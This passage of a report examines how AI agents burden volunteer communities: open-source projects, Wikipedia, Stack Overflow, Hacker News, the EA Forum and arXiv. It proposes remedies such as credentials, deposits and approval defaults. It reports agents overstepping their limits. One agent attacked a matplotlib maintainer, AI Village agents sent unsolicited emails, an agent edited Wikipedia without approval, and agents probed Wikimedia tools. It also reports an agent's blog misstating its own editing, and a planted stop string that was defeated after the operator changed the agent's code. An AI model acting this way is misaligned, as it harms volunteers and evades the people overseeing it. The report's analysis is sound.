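Pike was furious and said so publicly. But the email named AI Village and carried a notice that it came from an AI system, and Sage publishes its agents' activity, so Willison could reconstruct the whole sequence, including the minutes when the agent typed the address, the subject and the text. Sage changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. Replying to the criticism, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that Sage should probably have made the change sooner.

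AI Village had already had a warning that autumn, when its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, and many were never delivered because the agents had invented most of the addresses. After the December complaints, the agents moved on to designing ways of asking for consent first, according to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Because the agents had a known operator, one complaint could change the behavior of every agent in the project. Having a known operator didn't prevent the messages or compensate anyone for them. Binksmith thought the messages had wasted minimal time, but Willison objected to agents deciding to send them, because he thought a person should choose whether to take up a stranger's time.

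In the matplotlib case of February 2026, nobody outside could tell whom to complain to. The agent's GitHub account and blog didn't name its owner, and the operator came forward, anonymously, only about six days after the attack on Scott Shambaugh. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, the operator ran the agent with OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, gave it its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it was doing. The operator also shared the file of instructions that set the agent's personality. It largely matched the copy the agent had published, so the operator and the agent were probably connected, but there were no logs beyond the agent's public activity to confirm who had decided what. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack,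 and 5% that a person had pretended to be an agent. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, and instead asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record and the operator to shut the agent down. The account then went quiet, and the operator remained anonymous.

### Tying an account to a person

On paper, GitHub already requires a human to be responsible for an automated account. Its terms of service have long forbidden automated registration but allowed machine accounts, which a person sets up to carry out automated tasks. That person must provide a valid email address and is responsible for what the account does. Each person may have only one free machine account alongside their own. An agent that submits patches from a properly registered machine account therefore has an owner, at least in GitHub's records.

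A valid email address doesn't identify anyone, and an operator who ignores GitHub's terms can register more accounts while posing as an ordinary person. The terms are still useful because they give GitHub grounds to suspend an account that behaves like an undeclared agent, and GitHub can see the pattern across projects even when each maintainer sees only one pull request. GitHub could also show maintainers which accounts are machine accounts, but that would help only to the extent that operators register them honestly or GitHub looks for undeclared ones.

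A stronger link would come from an identifier that the agent carries with it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, from January 2025, Tobin South and colleagues propose building one on the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. Applied to a pull request, it would work roughly like this:

1. The operator proves who they are to an identity provider, which might be a company they already have an account with.
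2. The operator issues the agent a digital credential that records who delegated the work and what the agent may do, such as "open pull requests in these three projects".
3. The agent presents the credential to GitHub with each submission.
4. GitHub checks that the credential is genuine, still valid and covers the action.

If the agent misbehaves, the operator or the provider can revoke the credential. A ban could then apply to any account the operator uses, which is the main thing missing today.

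The login standards exist, but agent credentials that projects can rely on for pull requests are still a proposal. Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, some because their employer or government might object to their work. Asking everyone to prove their identity would drive some of them away and create a store of personal data that could leak. The provider could instead know the person's identity while the project sees only a stable pseudonym. The project could still ban that pseudonym, and a court could order the provider to reveal the name in a serious case. People who can't or won't show an identity document to any provider would still be left out.

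Evasion is a harder problem. If agents need credentials and people don't, an operator can run an agent through an ordinary account, and a maintainer who sees only the patch can't tell that an agent submitted it. Credentials would work better if projects rewarded them instead of requiring them. For example, a project could allow a credentialed agent more open pull requests than an unknown account, which would give honest operators a reason to identify themselves.

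Projects can also rely on people who already know the contributor. According to the timeline in *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch in February 2026. It requires someone to vouch for a person before they can take part. Vouch needs no official documents and works for pseudonyms. It also makes the vouching person answerable to some extent, since maintainers will trust them less if they vouch for careless people. But a newcomer who knows nobody is in the same position as a disposable account until someone is willing to vouch for them.

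### Making careless submissions expensive

The great advantage of a deposit over a ban is that it can affect an operator whom nobody can identify. In a comment below Shambaugh's post, a reader called Borgquite suggested that projects accept pull requests from agents for a Bitcoin fee worth $100, and thought many people would then decide it was too risky to run agents like this one. That is probably true, but a fee that high would stop almost everyone. In the earlier example, a merge was worth $20 to the submitter, so even a patch certain to be merged wouldn't repay a $100 fee.

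A refundable deposit is more promising, because careful contributors usually get their money back. Suppose a project asks for $10 and keeps it only if the submitter clearly hasn't checked the work. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly keep 5% of careful contributors' deposits and catch 80% of careless submissions. The table compares this deposit with an ordinary $10 fee. As before, the careless patch costs 50 cents to produce and has a 5% chance of being merged. The careful one costs $5 and has a 60% chance.

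| Submitter's expected gain or loss (illustrative) | Careless patch | Careful patch |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | +$0.50 | +$7.00 |
| $10 fee | −$9.50 | −$3.00 |
| $10 refundable deposit | −$7.50 | +$6.50 |

Unlike the fee, which also discourages careful patches, the deposit discourages only careless ones. This depends on reviewers being able to tell the two apart quickly. If they have to study each patch before deciding whether to return the money, the deposit saves them little time on each one, though fewer careless patches should arrive.

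Even a refundable deposit keeps out people who can't spare $10 or don't have a bank card. Projects could waive the deposit for anyone who has had a patch merged, and let a newcomer avoid it by first discussing the problem in an issue. They could charge only agents, but operators would then have another reason to pass them off as people. Keeping forfeited deposits would also give a project an incentive to find fault with submissions. Sending them to a charity would remove that incentive, but reviewers would then go unpaid for their time.

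Deposits for pull requests are still only an idea. Software for holding small sums is easy to build, but volunteer projects would have to deal with refunds, disputes and tax, which would take time from the few people who already maintain them.

### Defaults set by agent makers

The makers of agent software could prevent a lot of accidental slop by requiring agents to get approval before publishing. Curtis, another reader of Shambaugh's post, described building such an agent. It can draft an email or a post, but a separate layer of software holds the draft until the operator approves it. Curtis argued that this setup would have held the attack on Shambaugh in a queue.

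The separate layer matters because a model may not follow its instructions. AI Village relied on an instruction when it told its agents to stop emailing strangers. Willison at first thought disabling their email accounts would have been better, then realized that an agent with free use of a web browser could register for another one. A reliable block would have to cover every route the agent has to the public, including the browser, and that would also stop it from doing much of its legitimate work.

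Some coding agents already ask for permission before they run commands, so this remedy partly exists. But operators can usually turn these requests off, and anyone can modify open-source agent software to remove them. When the matplotlib agent asked its operator about comments on GitHub, the operator often replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

Defaults can still do a lot of good, because many people never change them. They would mostly affect well-meaning operators who haven't thought about the maintainer, and Lamb thinks most people who send agents to fix bugs are like that. A request for approval also restores some of the limit that a person's patience used to impose. An operator who spends ten minutes reading each patch can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour day. One who clicks "yes" without reading can approve thousands, but has still made a decision that others can hold them to.

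### Payments from AI companies

Model companies earn money when agents write patches, while maintainers spend time reviewing them. If the companies paid toward reviewing, they would bear some of that burden. Koren and colleagues' proposal that AI companies pay developers according to how often agents use their packages is the most developed plan of this kind, but it would compensate developers for lost users rather than for time spent on unwanted patches. A charge for each pull request that an agent opens in someone else's project would more closely match the reviewing burden.

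OpenAI's Codex opened over 400,000 pull requests in two months. Paying for a review of each one, at the $15 used in the earlier example, would cost about $6 million, which is a rough upper limit for one company. The actual cost would be far lower because many of those pull requests were in the users' own projects. A large AI company could easily afford it.

Deciding who owes what is harder. Agents don't have to sign their work, so a charge based on signatures would reward companies whose agents leave them out. It would also miss open-weight models that people run themselves. A charge based on a company's revenue would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't depend on how much trouble the company's agents caused, so the company would save nothing by improving their defaults.

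Money also can't quickly produce people who know a project's code. It can let a volunteer who already knows the code work fewer hours elsewhere, and curl's support contracts help pay for its full-time staff in this way. So far AI companies have mostly offered help in kind. In February 2026 Anthropic began giving maintainers and core contributors six months of free access to one of its most expensive Claude subscriptions. This may speed up some reviewing, but it doesn't pay for maintainers' time, and it is a gift that Anthropic can withdraw. Requiring companies to pay regularly for the review work their products create is still only a proposal.

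### Taking an operator to court

The law can already hold an operator responsible in some cases. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An operator sued there over an agent's false accusations couldn't avoid liability just by showing that the agent wrote them on its own. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case, including the operator's fault where the law requires it.

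Not knowing who runs an agent is less of an obstacle in court than in a pull request. In the United States, someone can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over the account's records. Those records may lead only to a throwaway email address and a rented server, and each further step to identify the operator costs money. The records must also still exist, so platforms have a good reason to keep them when they suspend an account.

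A lawsuit makes no sense for ordinary AI slop. One bad pull request wastes perhaps half an hour of a maintainer's time, and courts seldom award damages for lost time when the two parties had no contract. The total harm across hundreds of projects may be large, but no single maintainer has lost enough to justify suing. Liability therefore works much better for defamation, stolen data or sabotage than for a flood of bad pull requests.

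Legislators could instead make the companies further along the chain liable, since they are easier to find and can afford to pay. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over harm caused by defects. The threat of such claims might lead companies to adopt safer defaults without anyone going to court.

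But strict liability for every maker of agent software could hurt the volunteers it was meant to protect. Much of that software is itself open source, and a hobbyist who gives a program away can't supervise the strangers who run it or afford to insure against the harm they cause. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a maintainer still couldn't use them to claim compensation for time spent on a worthless patch.

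## What happened when agents reached Wikipedia?

Wikipedia had rules for automated editing long before AI agents existed. Programs known as bots have edited the encyclopedia since 2002, and its bot policy makes each bot's operator responsible for the bot's edits, including repairing any damage. Like an open-source project, Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check strangers' work, but almost anyone can change most articles without prior approval.

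### Reverts, histories and bot approval

Every Wikipedia article has a public history that lists each edit and who made it. Any editor who notices a bad edit can revert it to the earlier version in seconds. Volunteer patrollers review new articles, and approved bots revert obvious vandalism faster than a person could. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can restrict who may edit a page with repeated problems.

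A bot has to earn permission before it edits articles. On the English-language Wikipedia, the process usually has four steps:

1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do.
2. Other editors comment and ask questions. The operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that editors agree the task is worth doing.
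3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled volunteers, authorizes a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.
4. The group approves or declines the task. An approved bot runs from its own account, which must identify the operator.

A new automated task usually needs a new request for approval. Any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval, even if its edits are good. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving license, because driving without one can get you in trouble no matter how well you drive.

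The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling mistakes. An agent that picks its own subjects and writes about them does something much harder. But Wikipedia did accept automated articles in 2002, when a bot called rambot turned US census data into short articles about American towns. Its articles followed a fixed pattern and drew on one reliable source, so anyone who checked a few of them learned a good deal about the rest. That isn't true of articles that a language model writes on different subjects from different sources.

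### The case of TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modeling company Covexent, told his AI agent, Tom, to contribute to Wikipedia articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). He thought that important material was missing and that "tom bot could probably do a decent job of adding it" (quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook*, 2026). The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, as the matplotlib agent did.

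An AI agent using the account name TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles. A blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* lists three of them: Long Bets, about a site for public wagers on the distant future, and Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, about methods for training and supervising AI.

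Accounts differ on how long and how heavily the agent edited. *TomWikiAssist*, in the newsletter The Wikipedian, dates the first edits to the first week of March 2026, but the agent's blog describes "editing for weeks" before anyone objected. Both can't be right, because patrollers flagged the account on March 6. The blog also describes editing "at scale", whereas The Wikipedian describes a pace and volume like a human editor's. The newsletter is the better source on both points, since the blog post is a language model's account of its own past.

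The patrollers noticed the account because of its writing style, not a factual error. The Wikipedian calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. When the patrollers raised the matter, the account replied that it was an AI agent. It put a notice on its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its edits, although the bot policy made Jacobs responsible for them.

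Under a guideline adopted on November 24, 2025, editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). The bot policy also required approval, which nobody had requested. An editor blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot, so nobody had to judge whether the articles were any good.

Before the block, another editor had tried to halt the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, making the model stop responding. Like the note about robot emojis at awesome-mcp-servers, this relied on the agent reading planted text. According to The Wikipedian, it worked the first time. A few days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what the account was for. Blocked accounts can usually still post on their own talk page, and the agent replied at length and named its operator. Someone posted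 the string again, but it had no effect. An editor who checked public code records found that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. Gizmodo reports only that the string failed, which may refer to the second attempt.

The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected to the word "clanker" (a slur for robots) and asked an uninvolved editor to file a formal complaint on its behalf. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page as well.

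*The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), posted on the agent's blog on March 12, complains about the editors' questions and explains that "Bryan set a direction and I made the specific choices". It accepts that the block was fair but doesn't mention the conduct complaint. The agent also posted about the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Jacobs, the agent's operator, called the block an overreaction. He also told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog is weak evidence of what an agent does unprompted. The choice of articles is better evidence, because Jacobs and the agent gave matching accounts of it.

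For Wikipedia's purposes, it made little difference exactly how autonomous an agent was. Some editors suspected a hoax, and one replied that they would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. They can do this because the bot policy requires approval in advance. An administrator only has to decide whether an account is automated and unapproved, whereas a maintainer who gets an agent's pull request usually has to decide whether the patch is worth reading.

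That decision was easy because the account admitted it was an agent. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which hide an account's origin behind ordinary home internet connections. It stopped editing, and administrators blocked it. In a discussion that began in mid-February and drew over 140 comments, some editors argued that the existing rules on bot-like editing cover agents. Others replied that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. The rules require approval for slow bots as well as fast ones, but speed was one of the main ways to recognize a bot.

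### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia's first strong measure against AI text was a faster way to delete articles. Deletion normally involves a discussion that can last a week, during which someone with a chatbot can create many more articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that in August 2025 editors let administrators delete certain AI-generated articles without that discussion. The rule covers articles whose author plainly didn't check the output. Typical signs are a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references to works that don't exist.

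The rule takes little effort to apply because it covers only obvious cases. It probably wouldn't apply to an article like Long Bets, with real references and no stray chatbot phrases. The November 2025 guideline closed part of this gap but covered only new articles, so editors could still use AI to expand or rewrite existing ones.

The present guideline dates from March 20, 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that the resulting text often violates the site's core content policies. These include the requirement that sources support what an article states. There are two exceptions:

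- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. By March 27, in the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits".
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*, they must be fluent enough to do this, and a separate guideline sets out the details.

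Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* puts the vote at 40 to 2. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* similarly describes overwhelming support among the more than 40 editors who took part in the discussion. They are a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, but the site normally lets whoever joins the discussion decide its rules. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with a smaller majority of almost two-thirds.

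Wikipedia's policy is much stricter than those of open source projects, most of which permit AI-assisted code if they have a written policy. One reason may be that a project can run automated tests on a patch, while no program can reliably check whether a paragraph is true and supported by its sources. Many Wikipedia editors also value human authorship for its own sake.

The March guideline applies to text, whoever or whatever submits it, so it covers a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, even though the bot policy does not. An unattended agent that only rearranges links falls under the bot policy but not the text guideline. An agent that writes articles violates both rules.

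Enforcing the text guideline is harder than enforcing the bot policy against an agent that identifies itself. Some people naturally write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence for sanctions. It directs editors to check whether the text follows the content policies and to look at the person's recent edits. This protects innocent editors, but an undisclosed agent whose work is accurate may never be sanctioned as a result.

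### How much AI text gets in

Researchers at Princeton University reported in October 2024 that about 5% of 3,000 articles created on the English Wikipedia that August appeared to be AI-generated. They calibrated their detection software to a false alarm rate of about 1% on articles from before ChatGPT. At that rate, about 29 of the roughly 150 flagged articles would have been false alarms. That leaves about 4% of new articles, plus any AI-written ones the software missed.

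The figure is more than two years old and counts AI text of any quality. Some of the flagged articles promoted businesses or political causes, while others covered harmless subjects whose authors may only have wanted help with the writing. The figure also provides no evidence about unattended agents, which were rare in 2024.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (Davis, 2026) describes what staff found at Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. While checking new editors' citations during the first half of 2025, they saw more and more signs of AI, such as bold type or bulleted lists in odd places. AI use wasn't always a problem in itself, but the text often failed verification, meaning that the sources it cited didn't support it.

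Failed verification takes much more work to find than an invented source. A quick search can show that a book doesn't exist, but to check a sentence against a real book, someone has to get hold of it and read the relevant pages. If an article has 20 citations and each takes five minutes to check, a thorough check takes an hour and 40 minutes, while an agent can write the article in a minute or two. An editor can stop checking after finding three bad citations and delete the article, so a good AI-written article may take longer to check than a bad one. Curl's maintainers had the same experience with accurate security reports.

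The evidence on total clean-up work is mostly testimony. During the 2025 debate on speedy deletion, a volunteer who reviews draft articles complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Since 2023, editors in WikiProject AI Cleanup have collected signs of AI writing and removed poor AI text. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) quotes one editor who said the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry". None of this shows how many hours editors spend on AI text, or what they would otherwise have done with the time.

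Wikipedia has also added automatic checks. Since December 2025 a filter has checked edits for signs of AI text, and since September 2026 another has checked for citations that an AI may have supplied. A third tool warns people who paste in text that still contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data. It became standard on the English Wikipedia on September 24, 2026, and on the other language editions two weeks later. The warning should help people who don't know the rules, but an agent that edits through Wikipedia's programming interface would presumably never trigger it, because the tool is part of the editing page.

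Like the detectors for AI-written code, these tools look for traces that a careful operator can remove. Editors have also had to change their methods. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the March guideline, discussed this and the problem of unreliable citations in an October interview in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Checking citations will probably stay useful for longer than looking for traces of AI, because natural-sounding prose doesn't make a false claim true.

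### Checking before or after publication

Most Wikipedia edits go live before they are checked, if they are checked at all, whereas open source maintainers check a pull request before merging it. A flood of AI-generated contributions therefore harms different people on Wikipedia than in open source.

| | Wikipedia article | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| When someone checks a change | Usually after readers can see it | Before users receive it |
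| Who can reject a change | Almost any editor | Maintainers |
| Bad work that nobody has checked | Misleads readers | Waits in the queue |
| Good work that nobody has checked | Helps readers at once | Waits in the queue |
| Undoing an accepted mistake | Restore the earlier text | Often harder, since other code may depend on it |

Suppose a small wiki and a software project each receive 60 contributions a week, half of them good, and each has volunteers who check 30 at random and always judge correctly. On the wiki, readers get all 30 good contributions immediately, but 15 bad ones stay up each week, so 150 are live after ten weeks. The software project accepts no bad code, but 15 good contributions go unreviewed each week, and after ten weeks its queue holds 300 submissions, half of them good.

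A flood of AI-generated edits doesn't delay a careful newcomer's work on Wikipedia as it does in open source, but readers can't easily tell which paragraphs anyone has checked. The damage is also harder to see, because maintainers can count open pull requests, while a false sentence in an article looks the same as a true one.

The damage from a bad edit depends on how many people read it before someone fixes it. An error that lasts an hour on a page with 10,000 views a day reaches about 400 readers, while one that lasts 200 days on a page with 20 views a day reaches 4,000. Popular pages have more people watching them, so errors there tend to be short-lived. An agent sent to fill gaps in the encyclopedia will mostly write on obscure subjects, where few people are likely to notice a mistake.

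Wikipedia checks some work before publication. Many new articles start as drafts that a volunteer must accept, and these reviewers face the same kind of queue as open-source maintainers. Wikipedia's new filters and warnings also move some checking closer to the moment of publication. Requiring approval for every change would protect readers better, but it would give editors a backlog like the maintainers', and a newcomer's correction to a date might wait for weeks.

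How well a wiki can undo edits depends on how many people are watching. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki in 2026. Like Wikipedia, that site was open to community edits, but it had far fewer people to notice them.

### Agents that used Wikipedia for other tasks

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that an investigation of its sites had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas that general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation suspects the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites through Wikimedia's servers.

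Agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. Others made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't respond to questions.

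Patrollers can't easily catch this kind of activity. The English Wikipedia's bot policy lets operators make a small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval, so an editor who saw one of these edits might have seen nothing wrong. The pattern emerged only when the Foundation's staff looked across its sites, and the Foundation complained about how much effort that took. The agents did harm mostly by using up server capacity and security staff's time, which volunteers can't protect by reverting edits, and very little of the harm came from bad articles.

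The Foundation wants AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit websites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them. Wikipedia's bot policy has always set the same expectation for individual operators. The policy works less well when a company's agents reach the site while doing another task, because nobody at the company planned to run a Wikipedia bot, so nobody would have thought to ask for approval.

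### Would accurate edits by agents be welcome?

The best argument for admitting agents, which Jacobs made, is that Wikipedia has many gaps and too few people to fill them. The agent also stressed on its blog that its edits cited verifiable sources. Readers benefit from an accurate, well-sourced article whoever wrote it. Because Wikipedia publishes articles before reviewing them, a good article by an agent doesn't have to wait in a queue behind others.

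Editors reply that someone still has to check whether it is accurate. Wikipedia's essay on large language models says AI-assisted edits should be a net benefit and not add to other volunteers' maintenance work. LLVM similarly asks that a contribution be worth more than the work of reviewing it. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent could cause more disruption than a human editor, even one using AI, because it "can just run wild 24 hours per day". In June 2026 Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales said that models invent less than they used to but that the problem is still "very, very bad", according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. Wales wouldn't let AI edit directly.

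These objections should weaken if agents become reliable enough. To test this, an operator could run a trial, modeled on the bot approval process, in which volunteers check a random sample of an agent's claims against their sources. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. Editors could then decide whether that was good enough, and might compare it with the error rate of human newcomers. At five minutes per claim, the checking would take 25 hours, which is a lot for one trial but very little if the agent went on to write thousands of articles. The operator would have to repeat the trial after switching models.

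A trial could not settle another objection, that people should write Wikipedia. Barkeep49, a longtime editor, told Adair, "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. For editors who share this view, even an accurate article by an agent is a loss, because it takes the place of one that a person might have written and argued over. Volunteers are entitled to care about that, although a reader who finds no article at all may not care. In practice, the March guideline fits these editors' view, since it makes no exception for accurate text.

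It allows for agents that don't write. Wales thinks they could alert editors to news on niche subjects that people would otherwise miss, and Wiki Education encourages its participants to use AI to find gaps in articles and sources to fill them. A person then decides what to add and writes it. A wrong suggestion doesn't mislead readers unless someone acts on it, but too many suggestions would leave editors with the same kind of queue that open-source maintainers face.

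## What has happened at forums, question sites and archives?

AI has harmed Stack Overflow mainly by giving people a reason not to use it. Programmers there answer each other's questions for free. Volunteers also edit posts, close duplicates and vote on answers, so anyone who later has the same problem can find a good solution.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Stack Overflow users began pasting in answers from ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and the site banned the practice on December 5. The site policy cited in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) still bans generative AI. It is hard to tell how well the ban works. Words that language models use unusually often have become more common in parts of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*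 (2026). But as with code, such traces can't show whether anyone checked an answer before posting it.

The larger change was that people took their questions to ChatGPT instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, tried to measure this. Activity on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect. They therefore compared Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

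The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 70 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 93 on the comparison sites. The method assumes that Stack Overflow would also have fallen to 93 without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a drop from 93 to 70, or about 25%.

The first version of the study estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts. The version published in 2024 put the fall in activity at about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, as Koren and colleagues note. The true effect was larger if some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, and smaller if something else drove people away from Stack Overflow alone. The researchers also found that ChatGPT replaced the site more for programming languages with more training data, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

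Since then, people have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. Users asked 1,442 in July 2026, or about 47 a day, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. That is 99.3% below the 2014 peak, which implies a peak of around 200,000 a month.

AI can't be responsible for all of Stack Overflow's decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack Overflow is almost dead*, the decline sped up in June 2020. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. The 25% estimate covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and no similar comparison exists for the much larger fall that followed.

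Stack Overflow's owners argue that the number of new questions is a poor measure of the site. They have a point, because the count leaves out people who read its roughly 24 million existing questions and 36 million answers. But those answers are little help with software released after they were written.

This is a loss of participation, the opposite of a flood of contributions. Volunteers have fewer people to help, and limiting submissions would make that worse. If a thousand programmers each ask a chatbot about the same new bug, they may all get a working answer, but nobody else can find or correct those answers. The models may eventually get worse too. A researcher named Sharma, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, noted that AI companies trained these models on sites like Stack Overflow and are now "thinning the source that created them". The loss resembles the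 one in Koren and colleagues' model, where AI users stop bringing developers any reward.

Coding agents were hardly used in mid-2023, so they contributed little to the early decline. Today's agents probably add to the decline, because they can often fix errors that their users would otherwise have posted questions about. Nobody has measured how much they add.

### Rules for human conversation

Readers' attention is the scarce resource on a discussion forum. If 1,000 people each spend 20 seconds on a generated comment before giving up on it, they lose more than five hours in total. Hacker News users do much of the sorting by voting on posts and flagging bad ones for the moderators.

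In December 2025 a Hacker News user complained in an *Ask HN* post about replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said", and asked whether the site should forbid them. The moderators later adopted a broader ban, which AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates to March 11, 2026. The site's guidelines now read: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans."

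This rule is stricter than Wikipedia's guideline, which lets editors use a model for basic copyediting. An encyclopedia article can be useful whoever wrote it, but people join a conversation partly to hear from each other, and an AI-written comment doesn't give them that even if it's accurate. The rule is hard on people who write English as a second language and use a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

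A few months later, in an *Ask HN* post that received 1,102 points, levkk proposed a way to flag linked articles as AI-generated. The rule on comments doesn't cover linked articles. The moderator dang confirmed in a reply that the site doesn't allow generated text, but wrote that "how to enforce it is a separate question". We can't tell whether the rule reduced the share of AI-written comments, because we have no figures for that share before and after March.

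The share of AI comments that comes from unattended agents is also unknown. One commenter on Hacker News guessed, plausibly, that most came from people copying text out of ChatGPT, not from autonomous agents. The rule applies to both, so moderators don't need to know which they are dealing with. But a person who is warned may stop, while an agent might continue until someone bans its account.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), first relied on users to disclose their use of AI. According to the policy that the EA Forum (2026) adopted on July 3, people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort generated text and said they had substantially edited it. The moderators therefore decided to label posts automatically, using scores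 from the AI detector Pangram.

The moderators had already been using Pangram to settle disputed cases and found it "remarkably accurate". That judgment may be partly circular, since they often had no other way of knowing who wrote a post. But a wrong label does less damage than a wrong ban, so a forum that labels posts can tolerate more detector mistakes than a project that uses a detector to exclude people. The label also saves readers time without requiring anyone to review the post first. However, the label doesn't distinguish an agent's post from one that a person generated and read carefully.

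### Limits at arXiv

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use arXiv to share papers before peer review, in which other experts judge a paper for a journal or conference. ArXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is genuine research that belongs on the site. They don't check every result, so moderation is much quicker than a full review, but it still requires someone who knows the field.

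Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that last month, about one for every four or five papers. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026.

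Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks, just as genuine patches wait while open source maintainers review slop. Staff have seen more very narrow papers, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI.

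They introduced four restrictions within a year:

| Start | Restriction |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and opinion papers need proof that a journal or conference has accepted them |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established author, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who clearly didn't check AI output face a one-year ban |
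| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

The ban holds authors responsible for whatever their tools produce, as many open source projects do. To avoid punishing the innocent, it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). An author who removes these signs without checking anything else therefore avoids the ban.

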